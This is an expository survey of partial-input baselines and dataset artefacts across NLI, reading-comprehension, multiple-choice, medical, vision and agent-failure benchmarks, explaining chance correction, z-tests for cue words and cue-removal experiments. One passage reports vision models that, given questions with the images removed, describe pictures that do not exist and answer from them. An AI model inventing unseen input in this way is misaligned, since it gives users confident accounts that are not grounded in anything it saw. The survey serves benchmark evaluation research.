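Three research groups published this test for NLI in 2018. Gururangan and colleagues used fastText, a simple classifier whose only features were single words and pairs of neighboring words. Given only the hypotheses, it labeled 67.0% of SNLI's test pairs correctly, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. They also tested MultiNLI, for which workers wrote hypotheses in the same way but from more varied texts, including fiction and telephone conversations. The classifier got 53.9% on one MultiNLI test set and 52.3% on the other, compared with about 35% for the most common label.

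Gururangan and colleagues traced the cues to the habits of the crowdworkers who wrote the hypotheses. The same few tricks work for almost any photo. To write something definitely true, a worker could make the caption vaguer, replacing "dog" with "animal", "guitar" with "instrument" or an exact number with "some". To write something that might be true, the worker could add a detail the caption did not mention, such as "tall", "sad" or a reason beginning with "because". To write something false, the worker could negate the caption or say that the people in the photo were sleeping, which rules out nearly any activity. Many of the photos showed dogs, which probably explains why "cat" is also a sign of contradiction.

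The instructions may have encouraged these habits. Their example about the two dogs used "animals outdoors" in the true caption and "to catch a stick" in the neutral one, and both patterns are among the strongest cues in the finished data.

The length of a hypothesis is also a cue to its label. About half of the SNLI hypotheses with 12 or more words are neutral, presumably because extra details make a sentence longer, and about half of those with five words or fewer are entailments. Statistical tests can identify individual cue words, but a classifier can use cues that nobody has identified.

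### From a score to a share of items

A hypothesis-only score of 67% does not mean that 67% of the items give away their answers, since some of the right answers are lucky guesses. Suppose that a share *g* of the items give the answer away completely, and that on the rest the classifier does no better than chance, *c*. Its score is then *g* + (1 − *g*)*c*, and solving for *g* gives

*g* = (score − *c*) / (1 − *c*)

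For SNLI, this share is (0.670 − 0.343) / (1 − 0.343), or about 0.50. The partial input reveals the answer for half the items, and lucky guesses on the other half account for the remaining 17 points of accuracy. For MultiNLI, the share is 29% on one test set and 26% on the other.

Most cues in real data only make an answer more likely, so it is false to assume that an item gives its answer away either completely or not at all. For example, 84% of the hypotheses in SNLI's training data that contain "sleeping" are contradictions. The share of items given away is therefore a convenient summary of how much the cues help, and it doesn't correspond to a specific set of items in SNLI. It also depends on the classifier. Feng and colleagues used BERT, a more capable language model, and got 70.1% from SNLI's hypotheses, which raises the share to 54%.

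Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) ran the test on ten datasets with a neural network in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*. The table shows their figures and adds the share given away.

| Dataset | Source of the hypotheses | Most common label | Hypothesis only | Share given away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPR | Templates | 65.4% | 86.6% | 61% |
| SNLI | Crowdworkers | 34.3% | 69.0% | 53% |
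| MultiNLI | Crowdworkers | 35.5% | 55.5% | 31% |
| SciTail | Science exam questions | 60.0% | 66.6% | 16% |
| JOCI | Automatic generation | 57.3% | 62.6% | 13% |
| FN+ | Premises with a word replaced | 57.5% | 61.1% | 9% |
| DPR, ADD-1, SICK, MPE | Various | 42–85% | No gain | 0% |

Poliak and colleagues point out that the hypothesis-only model made its largest gains relative to the baseline on SNLI and MultiNLI, where people wrote the hypotheses. After correction for chance, though, its score is higher on SPR than on either of them. Its uncorrected SPR score also beat the best published score for a model given the whole input, which was 80.6%.

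SPR's hypotheses are sentences such as "The judge was aware of the dismissing". Judges are usually aware of what happens in front of them, so world knowledge may explain part of the hypothesis-only score. Poliak and colleagues accept that using such knowledge can be a legitimate part of understanding language, even if it is not in the spirit of NLI. Using statistical quirks of the dataset is harder to defend, but a hypothesis-only score doesn't separate the two.

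### Reading comprehension

A reading-comprehension item has a passage and a question, so a tester can withhold either one. Kaushik and Lipton tried each on five popular benchmarks, and the table shows four of them.

| Benchmark | Whole input | Question only | Passage only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children's Book Test (missing names) | 74.9% | 50.6% | 40.8% |
| Who-did-What | 67.0% | 41.8% | 52.2% |
| CNN | 77.8% | 25.6% | 38.3% |
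| SQuAD (exact match) | 70.7% | 0.6% | 10.9% |

In the Children's Book Test, the passage is 20 sentences from a story and the question is the next sentence with a word missing. There are ten candidates for the missing word, so random guessing gets 10%. When the missing word was a preposition, a simpler model got 56.9% from the question alone and 55.2% with the story as well. This is unsurprising because the rest of a sentence usually narrows down the preposition.

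Kaushik and Lipton thought the CNN dataset, which is built from news articles, was more carefully made. Its makers had replaced the names of people and places with anonymous markers, so a model could not rely on what it knew about them. SQuAD, whose answers are stretches of text from the passage, did best.

The fifth benchmark, bAbI, consists of 20 simple tasks with computer-generated stories. On four of them, a model given randomly assigned questions did as well as a model given the right ones.

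Researchers often say that a new model scores higher because it is better at matching questions to passages. Kaushik and Lipton argue that nobody can check this without partial-input scores, because the model may only have become better at guessing from the passage. They suspect that researchers have little reason to publish such scores, since a dataset paper may be more likely to be accepted if it leaves out unflattering results.

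### Test items written by language models

Researchers now often use language models in place of crowdworkers. Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, gave GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral nearly the same instructions that SNLI's workers received. They then trained BERT on the hypotheses alone. Its accuracy was between 86% and 96% on the three generated datasets, compared with 72% on the matching part of SNLI. If chance is one third, BERT closed 79% to 94% of the gap between chance and perfect accuracy on the generated data, and 58% on SNLI.

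The language models used fewer stock strategies than the crowdworkers and repeated them more often. GPT-4 most often contradicted a caption by putting the people in water, and "swimming in a pool" appears more than 10,000 times in the training set it generated, which has about 134,000 pairs. A classifier that used only ten words scored over 60% on each generated dataset but barely beat always guessing the most common label on SNLI.

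Some of the patterns in SNLI's hypotheses also appeared in GPT-4's. A BERT model trained only on SNLI's hypotheses scored 88% on GPT-4's, higher than its score on SNLI. Proebsting and Poliak agreed with 94% of a sample of GPT-4's labels, so the labels were mostly right. They studied unfiltered output from models that are now several generations old, so newer models or careful filtering may do better. Anyone who builds a benchmark from model-written hypotheses still has good reason to run the hypothesis-only test.

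### Multiple-choice options without the question

*Artifacts or Abduction* (Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger, 2024) tested four language models on three multiple-choice benchmarks with the questions removed, leaving only the answer options. The prompt included a few worked examples in the same format. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, the model scored clearly higher than it would have by always choosing the most common letter. The highest score was 58.5%, on HellaSwag. People wrote the correct answers in that benchmark and a language model wrote the wrong ones, so a difference in style may have been enough to tell them apart.

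The result holds for newer models. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur and colleagues tested 12 models on 1,000 questions from each of three benchmarks, this time without worked examples. All 12 did well above chance when given only the answer options. On ARC, a set of school-science questions, GPT-5 got 55.7% this way, or 41% when corrected for random guessing among four options.

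Reasoning before answering helped more often when the model had the question. It significantly raised accuracy in 25 of 36 combinations of model and benchmark with the question, and in 15 of 36 without it. On SuperGPQA, which has graduate-level questions, a few models that answered immediately did almost as well without the question as with it. Their scores with the question are therefore weak evidence of graduate-level knowledge. When these models reasoned first, the gap between their scores with and without the question was noticeably wider.

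### Picture questions without the picture

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) gave four leading models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, the questions from six image and video benchmarks without the images or videos, and did not mention that anything was missing. The models often described a picture that did not exist and then based their answers on it. On average they kept 70–80% of their normal accuracy, with individual benchmarks ranging from 60% to 99%.

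These percentages overstate the problem because they do not allow for guessing. One of the benchmarks consists of yes/no questions, on which random guessing would score about 50%, at least half of any model's accuracy. On MMMU-Pro, which has four options per question, GPT-5.1 scored 48% without the pictures and 76% with them, so it kept 63% of its accuracy. But random guessing would score 25%, and GPT-5.1 was 23 points above that without the pictures and 51 points above it with them, so it kept 45% of its above-chance accuracy. That is still far too much for a test of vision, but the pictures clearly helped.

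Asadi and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 was less accurate on all three benchmarks they tried when they told it the image was missing and asked for its best guess than when they removed the image without saying so. Benchmark makers often use the first kind of prompt to find questions that models can answer without the image, so they may be missing some of these questions. The reason for the drop is unclear, but Asadi and colleagues suggest that a model becomes more cautious when it is told to guess.

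Training a model on the incomplete input can uncover even more. Researchers trained a small text-only model with 3 billion parameters on the questions from ReXVQA, a chest X-ray benchmark, with the X-rays removed. On held-out questions, it beat all the leading image models they tested and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MedQA-MM*, broke the score down further. They tested 13 configurations of open models on items from six medical benchmarks. Each item has an image, a question (often including a patient's history) and a list of options.

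| Input | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Image, question text and options | 62.6% |
| Question text and options | 54.0% |
| Image and options | 43.8% |
| Options only | 29.7% |

Adding the image raises accuracy by 14 points when the model otherwise sees only the answer options, but by only 9 when it also sees the question text. The text and the image partly point to the same answer, so the image's measured contribution depends on which other inputs are present. This overlap is not always a flaw, since a patient's history is supposed to help with a diagnosis. Wang and colleagues argue that whether a clue is legitimate depends on what the item is meant to test.

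### Why a low score does not clear a dataset

A partial-input model can find only cues that lie entirely within the part it sees. Feng and colleagues showed what it can miss by building an artificial dataset with one code word in each premise and another in each hypothesis. They chose the words so that the two together determine the label.

| | Hypothesis has B | Hypothesis has D | Hypothesis has F |
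|---|---|---|---|
| **Premise has A** | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
| **Premise has C** | Contradiction | Entailment | Neutral |
| **Premise has E** | Neutral | Contradiction | Entailment |

Each row and each column contains every label once. A model that sees only B in the hypothesis gets no information about the label, because the premise might contain A, C or E. The same is true of a model that sees only the premise. In a version of the dataset that contains only the code words, both partial-input tests therefore give chance accuracy. A model that sees both words can still get every item right by memorizing the label for each of the nine word pairs, without understanding entailment.

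Feng and colleagues then looked for something similar in SNLI. When they gave BERT the last noun of the premise along with the hypothesis, its accuracy rose from 70.1% to 74.6%, a gain equal to 15% of the items the hypothesis-only model got wrong. In one of these items, the hypothesis is "The young boy is crying" and the added noun is "camera". The model correctly answered "contradiction", apparently because children near cameras in the training data are usually smiling. Feng and colleagues call this an artefact because the noun looks useless to a person. That seems a little harsh, since people do tend to smile for cameras, but a model that sees only one noun from the premise cannot have compared the two sentences.

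Word overlap is another cue that a hypothesis-only test cannot detect. Gururangan and colleagues found that 8.8% of SNLI's entailed hypotheses consist entirely of words from the premise, compared with 0.2% of the other hypotheses. A model could learn to answer "entailment" for every such hypothesis.

The score can also be low because the partial-input model is weak or has too little to learn from. Of the ten datasets that Poliak and colleagues tested, the four with no gain were also the four smallest, with about 10,000 pairs or fewer. On these, the model gave the most common label every time. One of the four was SICK, and Gururangan and colleagues mention earlier research in which negation and word overlap strongly predicted SICK's labels, so the dataset probably contained cues that the model failed to learn.

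Using partial-input models to build a benchmark has the same weakness. SWAG, a multiple-choice benchmark, uses wrong answers selected because they fooled a group of such models and other simple classifiers. BERT, which received the whole input, then solved the benchmark easily. Feng and colleagues conclude that this method can produce items just hard enough to fool the models used to screen them.

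### Why a high score does not convict a model

A high partial-input score shows only that a shortcut exists. A model given the whole input may not use the shortcut, because it has better information. Srikanth and Rudinger compare such a model to a person who learns a task from examples that contain giveaways. The person has to rely on the giveaways if the teacher hides the context, but may well learn to do the task properly if the teacher shows everything.

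Srikanth and Rudinger's experiment with rewritten SNLI premises, in which RoBERTa mostly changed its answers when it should have, supports this. They also tested a related task, deciding whether an extra sentence makes a hypothesis more or less likely. A model given only the extra sentence got 65%, and one given the full input got 82%. They then chose 300 items that a simpler model had got right, most likely because of a cue, and rewrote the hypotheses so that the correct answer flipped. The full-input model still got about 75% of them right, while a classifier that only counted words and short phrases got 24%. They call partial-input baselines "agnostic warning signs", meaning that a high score is a reason to examine the full-input model but doesn't by itself show that the model is flawed.

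A full-input model can also be scored separately on the items that the partial-input model got wrong. Gururangan and colleagues did this with three NLI models. The best got 93.4% on the "easy" SNLI items, which fastText had labeled correctly from the hypothesis alone, and 72.7% on the "hard" ones. They concluded that such models rely heavily on artefacts. The gap is consistent with that, but a model that used only fastText's cues would have scored close to zero on the hard items, so the best model was evidently doing something else on most of them. Hard items may also be more difficult for reasons unrelated to cues, such as ambiguous wording.

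Scores on filtered items need careful interpretation because the usual chance-level baseline no longer applies. Asadi and colleagues propose removing every question that any of the models under comparison can answer without the picture. With three models, this removed 75% of MMMU-Pro. If all three had guessed at random, it would have removed 58%, since the chance that all three miss a four-option question is 0.75³, or 42%.

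On MicroVQA, a microscopy benchmark with five options per question, GPT-5.1's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 15.4% after filtering, below the 20% expected from guessing. This is probably because the filter keeps only questions on which the text led all three models to a wrong answer, which puts a model that sensibly combines the text and the picture at a disadvantage. Asadi and colleagues say the filtered scores are suitable only for comparing the models used in the filtering.

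Wang and colleagues' filtered and repaired set of 1,000 medical questions shows a similar effect. Accuracy with only the text and options is 5.2%, far below chance. Accuracy is also slightly lower with the whole input (26.6%) than with only the image and options (28.5%).

Changing only the cue in each item gives stronger evidence about a model. Wang and colleagues took 306 medical questions in which the correct option was noticeably longer or more specific than the others, and edited the options to remove the difference. Average accuracy fell by 6.6 points, and in many of the new errors the models chose wrong options that had been edited. The models had therefore been using the cue to some extent, although they kept most of their accuracy. Swapping in an unrelated premise or image is an easier version of the same test.

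### When a model works out the missing question

A system that answers from the options alone may not be using a superficial cue. One item in *Test-Time Reasoners* (Balepur et al.) has the options "oil", "coal", "trees" and "aluminum". Seeing only these options, a model reasoned that the question was probably "Which of the following is a renewable resource?" and chose "trees". This choice requires knowing which resources are renewable, which is what such a question tests. By contrast, picking the car engine because the other options belong in a kitchen requires no knowledge of exothermic reactions.

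To separate these cases, a tester can ask the model to write down its reasoning, then compare any question the model infers with the real one. If the two mean the same thing, the model probably used the intended knowledge to reach the answer. If they differ and the answer is still right, a cue or luck is more likely.

Balepur and colleagues read 180 pieces of such reasoning from three models on ARC. The models sometimes used superficial cues, such as choosing "1.5" because it was the "messiest" number. More often they recalled facts, eliminated false statements, looked for patterns among the options or tried to infer the question. When a model inferred a question, it matched the real one in 83% of cases where the model answered correctly and 9% of cases where it answered incorrectly. On MMLU, a benchmark of college-level subjects, the rates were 77% and 13%.

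This is good evidence that question inference is common, but the difference between 83% and 9% exaggerates how much it contributes to right answers. Suppose a model picks "trees" because it is the odd one out, then makes up a question to justify the choice. A question that fits the right option is much more likely to match the real one than a question that fits a wrong option, so the match rate would be higher for right answers even if the inferred question had played no part in choosing them.

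Balepur and colleagues treat a model's written reasoning as "soft evidence" because it does not always reflect how the model reached its answer. They checked the reasoning in several ways, such as duplicating the correct option or replacing it with nonsense. The models always either mentioned the change or switched their answers.

*Artifacts or Abduction* partly avoids the problem of made-up justifications. Balepur and colleagues first asked a model to infer the missing question, then had it answer the question it had inferred. This worked about as well as asking for the answer directly. They examined 43 ARC items on which the model chose the right option and wrote a question that one of the options could answer. In 42% of these, the inferred question had the same meaning as the original. The model, Llama 2, is much older, so this figure is not directly comparable with the 83%.

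A model may also be able to reconstruct a question from its answer options because it remembers the test. In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) asked 14 models to do this with medical exam questions, and the strongest models succeeded about a quarter of the time. They treat success as a rough sign that a model has seen the question before, because a list of diagnoses reveals little about a particular patient, though they accept that distinctive options might sometimes be enough to infer the question. Accuracy held up on the questions that the models could not reconstruct, so the high scores do not depend on whatever made reconstruction possible.

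The details of a reconstructed question can help show whether a model remembered the question or inferred it. If a model reproduces a patient's exact age, which the options do not imply, it has probably seen the question. In *Test-Time Reasoners*, none of the inferred questions matched the original word for word, which makes recitation less likely but does not rule out a looser memory. The 2024 experiments included a more direct check. They gave models the real question with all four options blank, or with the correct answer in all four places, so that only a model that remembered the correct letter could do well. The models rarely beat the baseline.

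Whether a benchmark maker should remove an item also depends on how models answer it without the question. In their *BenchMarker* audit, Balepur and colleagues found that models are much more accurate than usual on items they can answer from the options alone. However, the models were slightly less accurate on items that the tool flagged as having a shortcut than on the others. Removing every item that a model can answer without the question would therefore discard many sound items along with the flawed ones.

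Whether inferring the missing part counts against a benchmark depends on the skill the benchmark is meant to measure. If a model works out a science question from its answer options and then answers it, the answer is still evidence that the model knows some science, though not that it can read the question. A model that works out what an X-ray probably shows from the patient's history may know a great deal of medicine, but its answer is not evidence that it can read an X-ray.

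## Finding the cues that give answers away

A high partial-input score does not identify the cue that gives the answers away. To find it, a tester can start without a model, by counting how often each word appears with each label and looking for words that occur more often with one label than with the others.

### Ranking words by how far they lean

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) is a common measure of how strongly a word is associated with a label. It is the logarithm of the ratio of the label's share of items containing the word to its share of all items. When the labels are equally common, ranking words by PMI gives the same order as ranking them by the share of their items that have the label. In SNLI, for example, "sleeping" ranks high for contradiction.

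Rare words distort this ranking. A word that appears only once has the same label 100% of the time, so it ranks above "sleeping" even though its label may be a coincidence. Researchers usually ignore words below some minimum count, but the minimum is arbitrary.

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, replaced the arbitrary minimum with a significance test. For each word and label they calculate

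*z* = (*p* − *p*₀) / √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀) / *n*)

Here *n* is the number of times the word appears, *p* is the share of those appearances that have the label, and *p*₀ is the share we would expect if the word carried no information about the label.

Suppose a dataset has three equally common labels, so *p*₀ is 1/3, and 40% of the examples containing a certain word have the same label. If the word appears in 1,000 examples, *z* is 0.067 / 0.0149, or about 4.5. If it appears in 2,000, *z* is about 6.3. The word is associated with the label equally often in both cases, but the association is less likely to be a coincidence in the second.

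For a single word, a *z* above 2.3 would be significant at the 1% level. But SNLI has about 28,000 different words, so around 280 could pass by chance. Gardner and colleagues therefore divide the 1% level by 28,000 (a Bonferroni correction), which raises the threshold for *z* to about 5. The word in the example passes with 2,000 appearances but not with 1,000.

| Appearances | Share with one label needed to pass |
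|---|---|
| 100 | 57% |
| 1,000 | 41% |
| 10,000 | 36% |
| 100,000 | 34% |

A word that appears only three times, always with the same label, has a *z* of just 2.4 and doesn't make the list. A very common word can make it by appearing only slightly more often with one label than with the others. In SNLI, the words with the highest *z* for "neutral" are "for" and "to", which fits the workers' habit of adding a purpose to the caption. The word with the highest *z* for "entailment" is "there", perhaps because the example of a true caption in the workers' instructions began with it.

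A high *z* means that a lean is unlikely to be chance, not that it is large, so a tester should also check *p*. The number of flagged words is also a poor way to compare datasets. *ToMATO* (2025), which introduces a benchmark on inferring what other people think, reports that the test flags 1.2% of the vocabulary in its answer options, compared with 3.3% to 6.0% in three similar benchmarks. It flags words whose *z* is beyond 1.96 in either direction, without correcting for multiple tests, and about 5% of common words would pass that threshold by chance. The test also has more power on benchmarks that use each word more often, so the lower figure is only weak evidence that the new benchmark has fewer cues.

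The test considers one word at a time, so it misses cues that depend on a combination of words. *Leaving the barn door open for Clever Hans* (2024) instead trains a simple classifier to predict benchmark answers from the single words and two-word phrases in the prompts. If the classifier beats the no-skill baseline, its largest weights show which words and phrases to examine.

### Why more data from the same process does not help

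Gardner and colleagues also model how such cues arise. Suppose "amazing" appears equally often in positive and negative reviews, and someone builds a dataset by drawing reviews at random. Whenever they draw a negative review that contains "amazing", they discard it with probability *r* and draw again.

Out of 100 positive and 100 negative reviews with the word, the collector keeps all 100 positive ones and 100(1 − *r*) of the negative ones. The positive share is therefore

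*p* = 1 / (1 + 1 − *r*) = 1 / (2 − *r*)

With no bias, *p* is 50%. If the collector discards half of the negative reviews that contain the word, *p* is 67%, and if they discard all of them, it is 100%. Gardner and colleagues use this model because it approximates the result of many kinds of human bias, although people who write or choose examples do not literally work this way.

The formula does not include the size of the dataset. If *r* is only 0.1, *p* is 52.6%, and the observed share approaches that value, not 50%, as the dataset grows. With 1,000 appearances of the word, *z* is about 1.7, which is consistent with chance. With 10,000, *z* is about 5.3, which is above the threshold.

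Gardner and colleagues conclude that larger datasets are more likely to have artefacts, and their test flagged far fewer words in a random quarter of SNLI than in the whole dataset. The conclusion is true under their definition, which counts a word's correlation with a label as an artefact once it is statistically detectable. But the collection process is just as biased when the dataset is small, so a dataset may pass the test only because it has too few examples for the bias to be detected.

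Adding more writers helps only if their habits differ. One writer's fondness for a word can cancel out another's dislike of it, but shared instructions bias all the writers in the same way.

### Is every such correlation spurious?

Gardner and colleagues define a competency problem as a task in which no word by itself makes any label more likely than another. They argue that language understanding should be treated as a competency problem, which makes every correlation between a single word and a label spurious.

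"Competency Problems" (Gardner et al., 2021) uses the example of "amazing" in film reviews. A review that contains the word is probably positive, but a competent reader knows that it can also appear in a negated or sarcastic sentence, and works out the sentiment from the whole review. The paper argues that the correlation reflects how often reviewers write each kind of sentence, and that a system that relies on it has not shown that it can combine words into a meaning. The paper accepts that somebody who only wants to sort reviews accurately should use the correlation.

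This is broader than the usual meaning of "spurious". *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) explains that most sciences call a correlation spurious when it is not causal. For example, the height of the tide is correlated with the brightness of the night because both depend on the moon, but raising the tide would not light up the sky.

Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, uses the causal meaning to dispute the claim. Suppose that reviewers like pizza, so both "pizza" and "amazing" in "the pizza was amazing" correlate with positive reviews. Replacing "pizza" with "movie" leaves the review positive, but replacing "amazing" with "greasy" makes it negative. Another group of reviewers could easily dislike pizza, but would be unlikely to use "amazing" as an insult. A system that has learned "pizza" is therefore likely to fail on new reviewers'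 text, while one that has learned "amazing" is much safer.

Eisenstein also shows that words become correlated with labels without anything that should be called bias. Suppose a tenth of the sentences in each class contain a negation, so that most positive reviews say "was great" and a few say "wasn't disappointing". A positive adjective will then appear in 90% of the positive reviews and 10% of the negative ones. The correlation would disappear only if half of all sentences contained a negation, which is unlikely in any natural collection of reviews.

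The reverse can happen too, as a tiny dataset from Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, illustrates.

| Text | Label |
|---|---|
| very good | Positive |
| not bad | Positive |
| very bad | Negative |
| not good | Negative |

Each word appears once with each label, so no word is correlated with either label. But swapping any one word for its alternative reverses the label, so a word can help determine the answer without being correlated with it.

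Schwartz and Stanovsky use the dataset to make a different objection. A system could get all four items right by memorising the word pairs, and would then call "not very good" positive because it contains "very good". If correlations with single words are spurious because context can overturn them, so are correlations with pairs of words and longer phrases. A dataset without any of these correlations would contain nothing to learn. They add that some correlations are useful knowledge. For example, people are usually happy to receive a gift, and a reader should assume so unless told otherwise.

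Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, separate two kinds of cue by asking what would happen if somebody edited the text:

- The probability of necessity is the chance that the label changes if another word replaces the cue.
- The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the cue to an item with a different label produces the cue's label.

A director's name in a film review is rarely necessary or sufficient for determining the label, so a good system should ignore it. In NLI, by contrast, the word "not" is often necessary but rarely sufficient. The premise "The differential compounds to a hefty sum over time" contradicts "The differential will not grow", and nobody could tell this without reading the "not". But adding "not" to a sentence does not usually create a contradiction, so a good system should use the word together with the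 rest of the sentence rather than alone.

The two sides agree about most of the facts, and their disagreement matters less once the purpose is clear. The strict definition is useful for judging a score. If a system gets a review with "amazing" right, that item is poor evidence that it can combine words, whether or not the correlation is natural. The causal definition is better for deciding whether a dataset or model is faulty, because a model that ignored "amazing" would be worse at understanding reviews. Eisenstein seems right that this second decision can't be made by statistics alone. The *z* test produces a list of candidate cues, and someone who knows the task has to decide whether changing each one should change the answer.

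### Does the model use the cue?

To find out whether models use such cues, Gardner and colleagues tested trained models on single words. They placed each word in the premise with an empty hypothesis, then in the hypothesis with an empty premise, and averaged the probability the model gave to the word's label. For each label, they compared the 50 words with the highest *z* to the 50 with the lowest.

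In ALBERT, a small language model trained on SNLI, the high-*z* words raised the probability of their label by 14.7 percentage points for entailment, 12.5 for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. In RoBERTa trained on RTE, a dataset about a hundredth of the size, the increase was only 2.2 points. The models had evidently learned which label individual words tend to appear with. However, real items are longer than the single words tested here, and Gardner and colleagues caution that a model may treat the same word differently in a full sentence.

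Tests with full sentences have a different problem when the cue is necessary. Deleting "not" may change the correct answer, so a tester has to keep the cue and change something else, and the model may fail because of that other change. Joshi and colleagues show how much this can matter for word overlap between premise and hypothesis. They trained RoBERTa on MultiNLI and tested it on pairs with high overlap but no entailment. It got 56% right on HANS, a set of pairs built to test this cue, and 94% on such pairs from MultiNLI itself. BERT got 13% and 83%. Many HANS pairs depend on grammar that is rare in MultiNLI, such as the passive voice, so the low scores partly reflect unfamiliar sentences.

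### Proposing cues and then removing them

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) searches for cues and tests whether a model uses them, in four main steps.

1. A language model, GPT-4o, reads training items without their labels and proposes surface patterns. It writes each pattern as a line of code that is true or false for any item, such as "the hypothesis contains 'no', 'not' or 'never'".
2. A statistical test keeps the patterns that are associated with a label in one part of the data and again in a separate part.
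3. A screening step looks at items that contain the pattern but have a different correct label. If the model gives the pattern's label more often on these than on items without the pattern, it may be relying on it.
4. GPT-4o rewrites items to remove the pattern without changing the correct label. The code confirms that the pattern is gone, and a second language model checks the label. If the model under test used the pattern, its probability for that label should fall.

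Screening uses only existing items, so anyone with a model's individual answers can do it. The rewriting step is still needed because items with the pattern may differ in other ways, so screening alone cannot show that the pattern caused the errors.

GPT-4o proposed 625 patterns on 5,000 items from MultiNLI, and the first two steps reduced these to 10. Ravuru and Srivastava then tested versions of BERT and RoBERTa trained on MultiNLI. They counted a cue as confirmed if removing it lowered the probability significantly and by more than 3 percentage points. They confirmed nine of the ten cues for BERT and six for RoBERTa. The table shows five of the ten. The odds ratio is the odds of the label when the cue is present divided by the odds when it is absent.

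| Cue | Label | Odds ratio | Change in BERT's probability (points) | Confirmed for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two words in common | Entailment | 3.5 | −15.0 | Both |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as premise | Neutral | 3.3 | −11.1 | Both |
| Negation in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.9 | −7.9 | Both |
| "There", "is", "are" or "was" in the premise, "no" or "none" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 5.4 | −6.8 | BERT only |
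| "Always", "all" or "every" in the premise, "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.0 | −7.4 | Neither |

The test did not confirm that either model relies on the cue with the highest odds ratio, and Ravuru and Srivastava present this as proof that a strong association in the data does not guarantee that a model exploits it. This is weak evidence because the test had only 27 pairs of original and rewritten items. The average fall in probability was about as large as for ordinary negation, which had 421 pairs, and by their own estimate the test had about a one in three chance of detecting an effect of that size. The fourth cue in the table is better evidence. It had 78 pairs, and removing it left RoBERTa's probability almost unchanged, although BERT's fell.

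Ravuru and Srivastava repeated the procedure with BERT on two sets of film reviews, where it found patterns such as the words "terrible" and "excellent". The average odds ratio was about 5, but they confirmed none of the 13 cues they could test, and removing a cue changed the probability by less than 1 point on average. They say they expected this because such words express what the task measures.

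BERT may still use sentiment words despite this result. The rewriting has to keep a negative review negative, so if it removes "terrible", other words still have to express the same opinion, and a model that simply counted negative words could give the same answer. The test detects reliance on a cue beyond its contribution to the meaning. It is therefore a reasonable practical version of the causal definition, but not of the stricter one that Gardner and colleagues propose.

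A human reviewer also found that only 45 of 50 rewritten NLI items had kept their correct label. When an item contained several cues, GPT-4o removed them together, so the fall in probability may overstate the effect of any one cue. The procedure finds only cues that can be expressed in a line of code, so it misses many differences of topic or style.

However, the method can find cues that are not words. Ravuru and Srivastava ran the first two steps on RewardBench 2, which tests whether a model can pick the better of several answers. In one part of the benchmark, nine of the ten strongest patterns concerned length or formatting. They did not test whether any model used these patterns.

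### Cues in the position of the answer

The position of the correct answer can also be a cue, as recent benchmarks about AI agents show. An agent carries out a task in many steps, such as searching a database and then changing a booking. The benchmarks give a judge model logs of failed runs and test whether it picks the step labelled as faulty. A rule such as "always choose the last step" ignores what happened in the run, so it is a no-skill baseline.

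*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) tested this rule on runs in which agents served simulated airline and shop customers. The rule was right on 67%, 88% and 96% of the failures in three groups of runs, and GPT-4o did worse in all three.

The rule scores well mostly because of how they labelled the runs. They replayed each failure to find the first action after which the correct outcome was no longer possible. In one large set, only 66 of 596 failures, or 11%, had such an action. In the rest, the agent gave up while success was still possible, so they labelled the point where it gave up, which is nearly always at the end. When they scored only failures with a verified faulty action, the rule's score fell to near chance. Very short runs also raise the rule's score. In the group where it scored 88%, 14 of the 34 failed runs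 had only one step, so any rule would have been right on those.

A judge can also score badly because it applies a different definition of a faulty step. Mistral-Small-24B, an open model, found 41% of the labelled steps in that group, but 85% after Naagarajan and Streif told it to count the point of giving up as the faulty step.

The researchers acknowledge that their high figures do not show that other benchmarks have the same problem, because they wrote the labelling rule themselves. On one half of Who&When, an earlier benchmark, always choosing the first step scores 16%, while published methods score between 13% and 52%. Because the best position varies, the researchers recommend choosing the best of the first, middle and last positions on half of the runs, scoring that rule on the other half, and reporting how far a method's score exceeds the rule's.

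Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, examined Who&When Pro, whose makers created failures by inserting an error at a chosen step. They tested a rule that picks either the last or the second-to-last step, whichever was correct more often on other tasks for the same agent system. The rule picked the correct step in 51.4% of the 6,257 text runs and in 78.8% of those from a system called MathChat.

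The position rule was right in only two of the 311 runs from ALFAgent, which plays text games, but these runs had another cue. ALFAgent writes down its reasoning at each step, yet the log contains no reasoning after the inserted error. Choosing the last step with any reasoning therefore gives the right answer in 310 of the 311 runs, and a program can do this without interpreting the text. GPT-4.1 found the error in 58.8% of the runs.

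The wording of the faulty steps also gave them away. A simple word-based classifier that scored each ALFAgent step separately found the error in all 311 runs. Some of the steps contain an obvious mistake, such as the agent deciding that a CD will do in place of a cellphone, so this result may not be an artefact. Xu and Gao could not determine whether the classifier had picked up such mistakes or traces of how the benchmark's makers inserted them.

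### Moving the cue but not the error

Xu and Gao tested whether judges used the point where the reasoning stops to locate the error. In each 30-step ALFAgent run, they filled every empty reasoning field after the error with a plausible sentence about the task, so that the reasoning continued to step 30. They left the actions, results and faulty step unchanged. A judge should now switch its answer to step 30 if it looks for the last step with reasoning, but not if it looks for the mistake.

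GPT-4.1 lost 4 points of accuracy and Claude Sonnet 5 lost 9. None of the 361 correct answers they had given at the old stopping point moved to step 30, so these judges were not following the cue.

Xu and Gao also trained two small open models on ALFAgent's labels, twice each. All four judges scored at least 99.7% on the original runs, about 41 points above GPT-4.1. With the added reasoning, the two versions of the smaller model lost 98 and 99 points, and those of the larger model lost 36 and 31. Little of this loss comes from the extra text alone, because the larger model lost only 4.5 points from it before the training.

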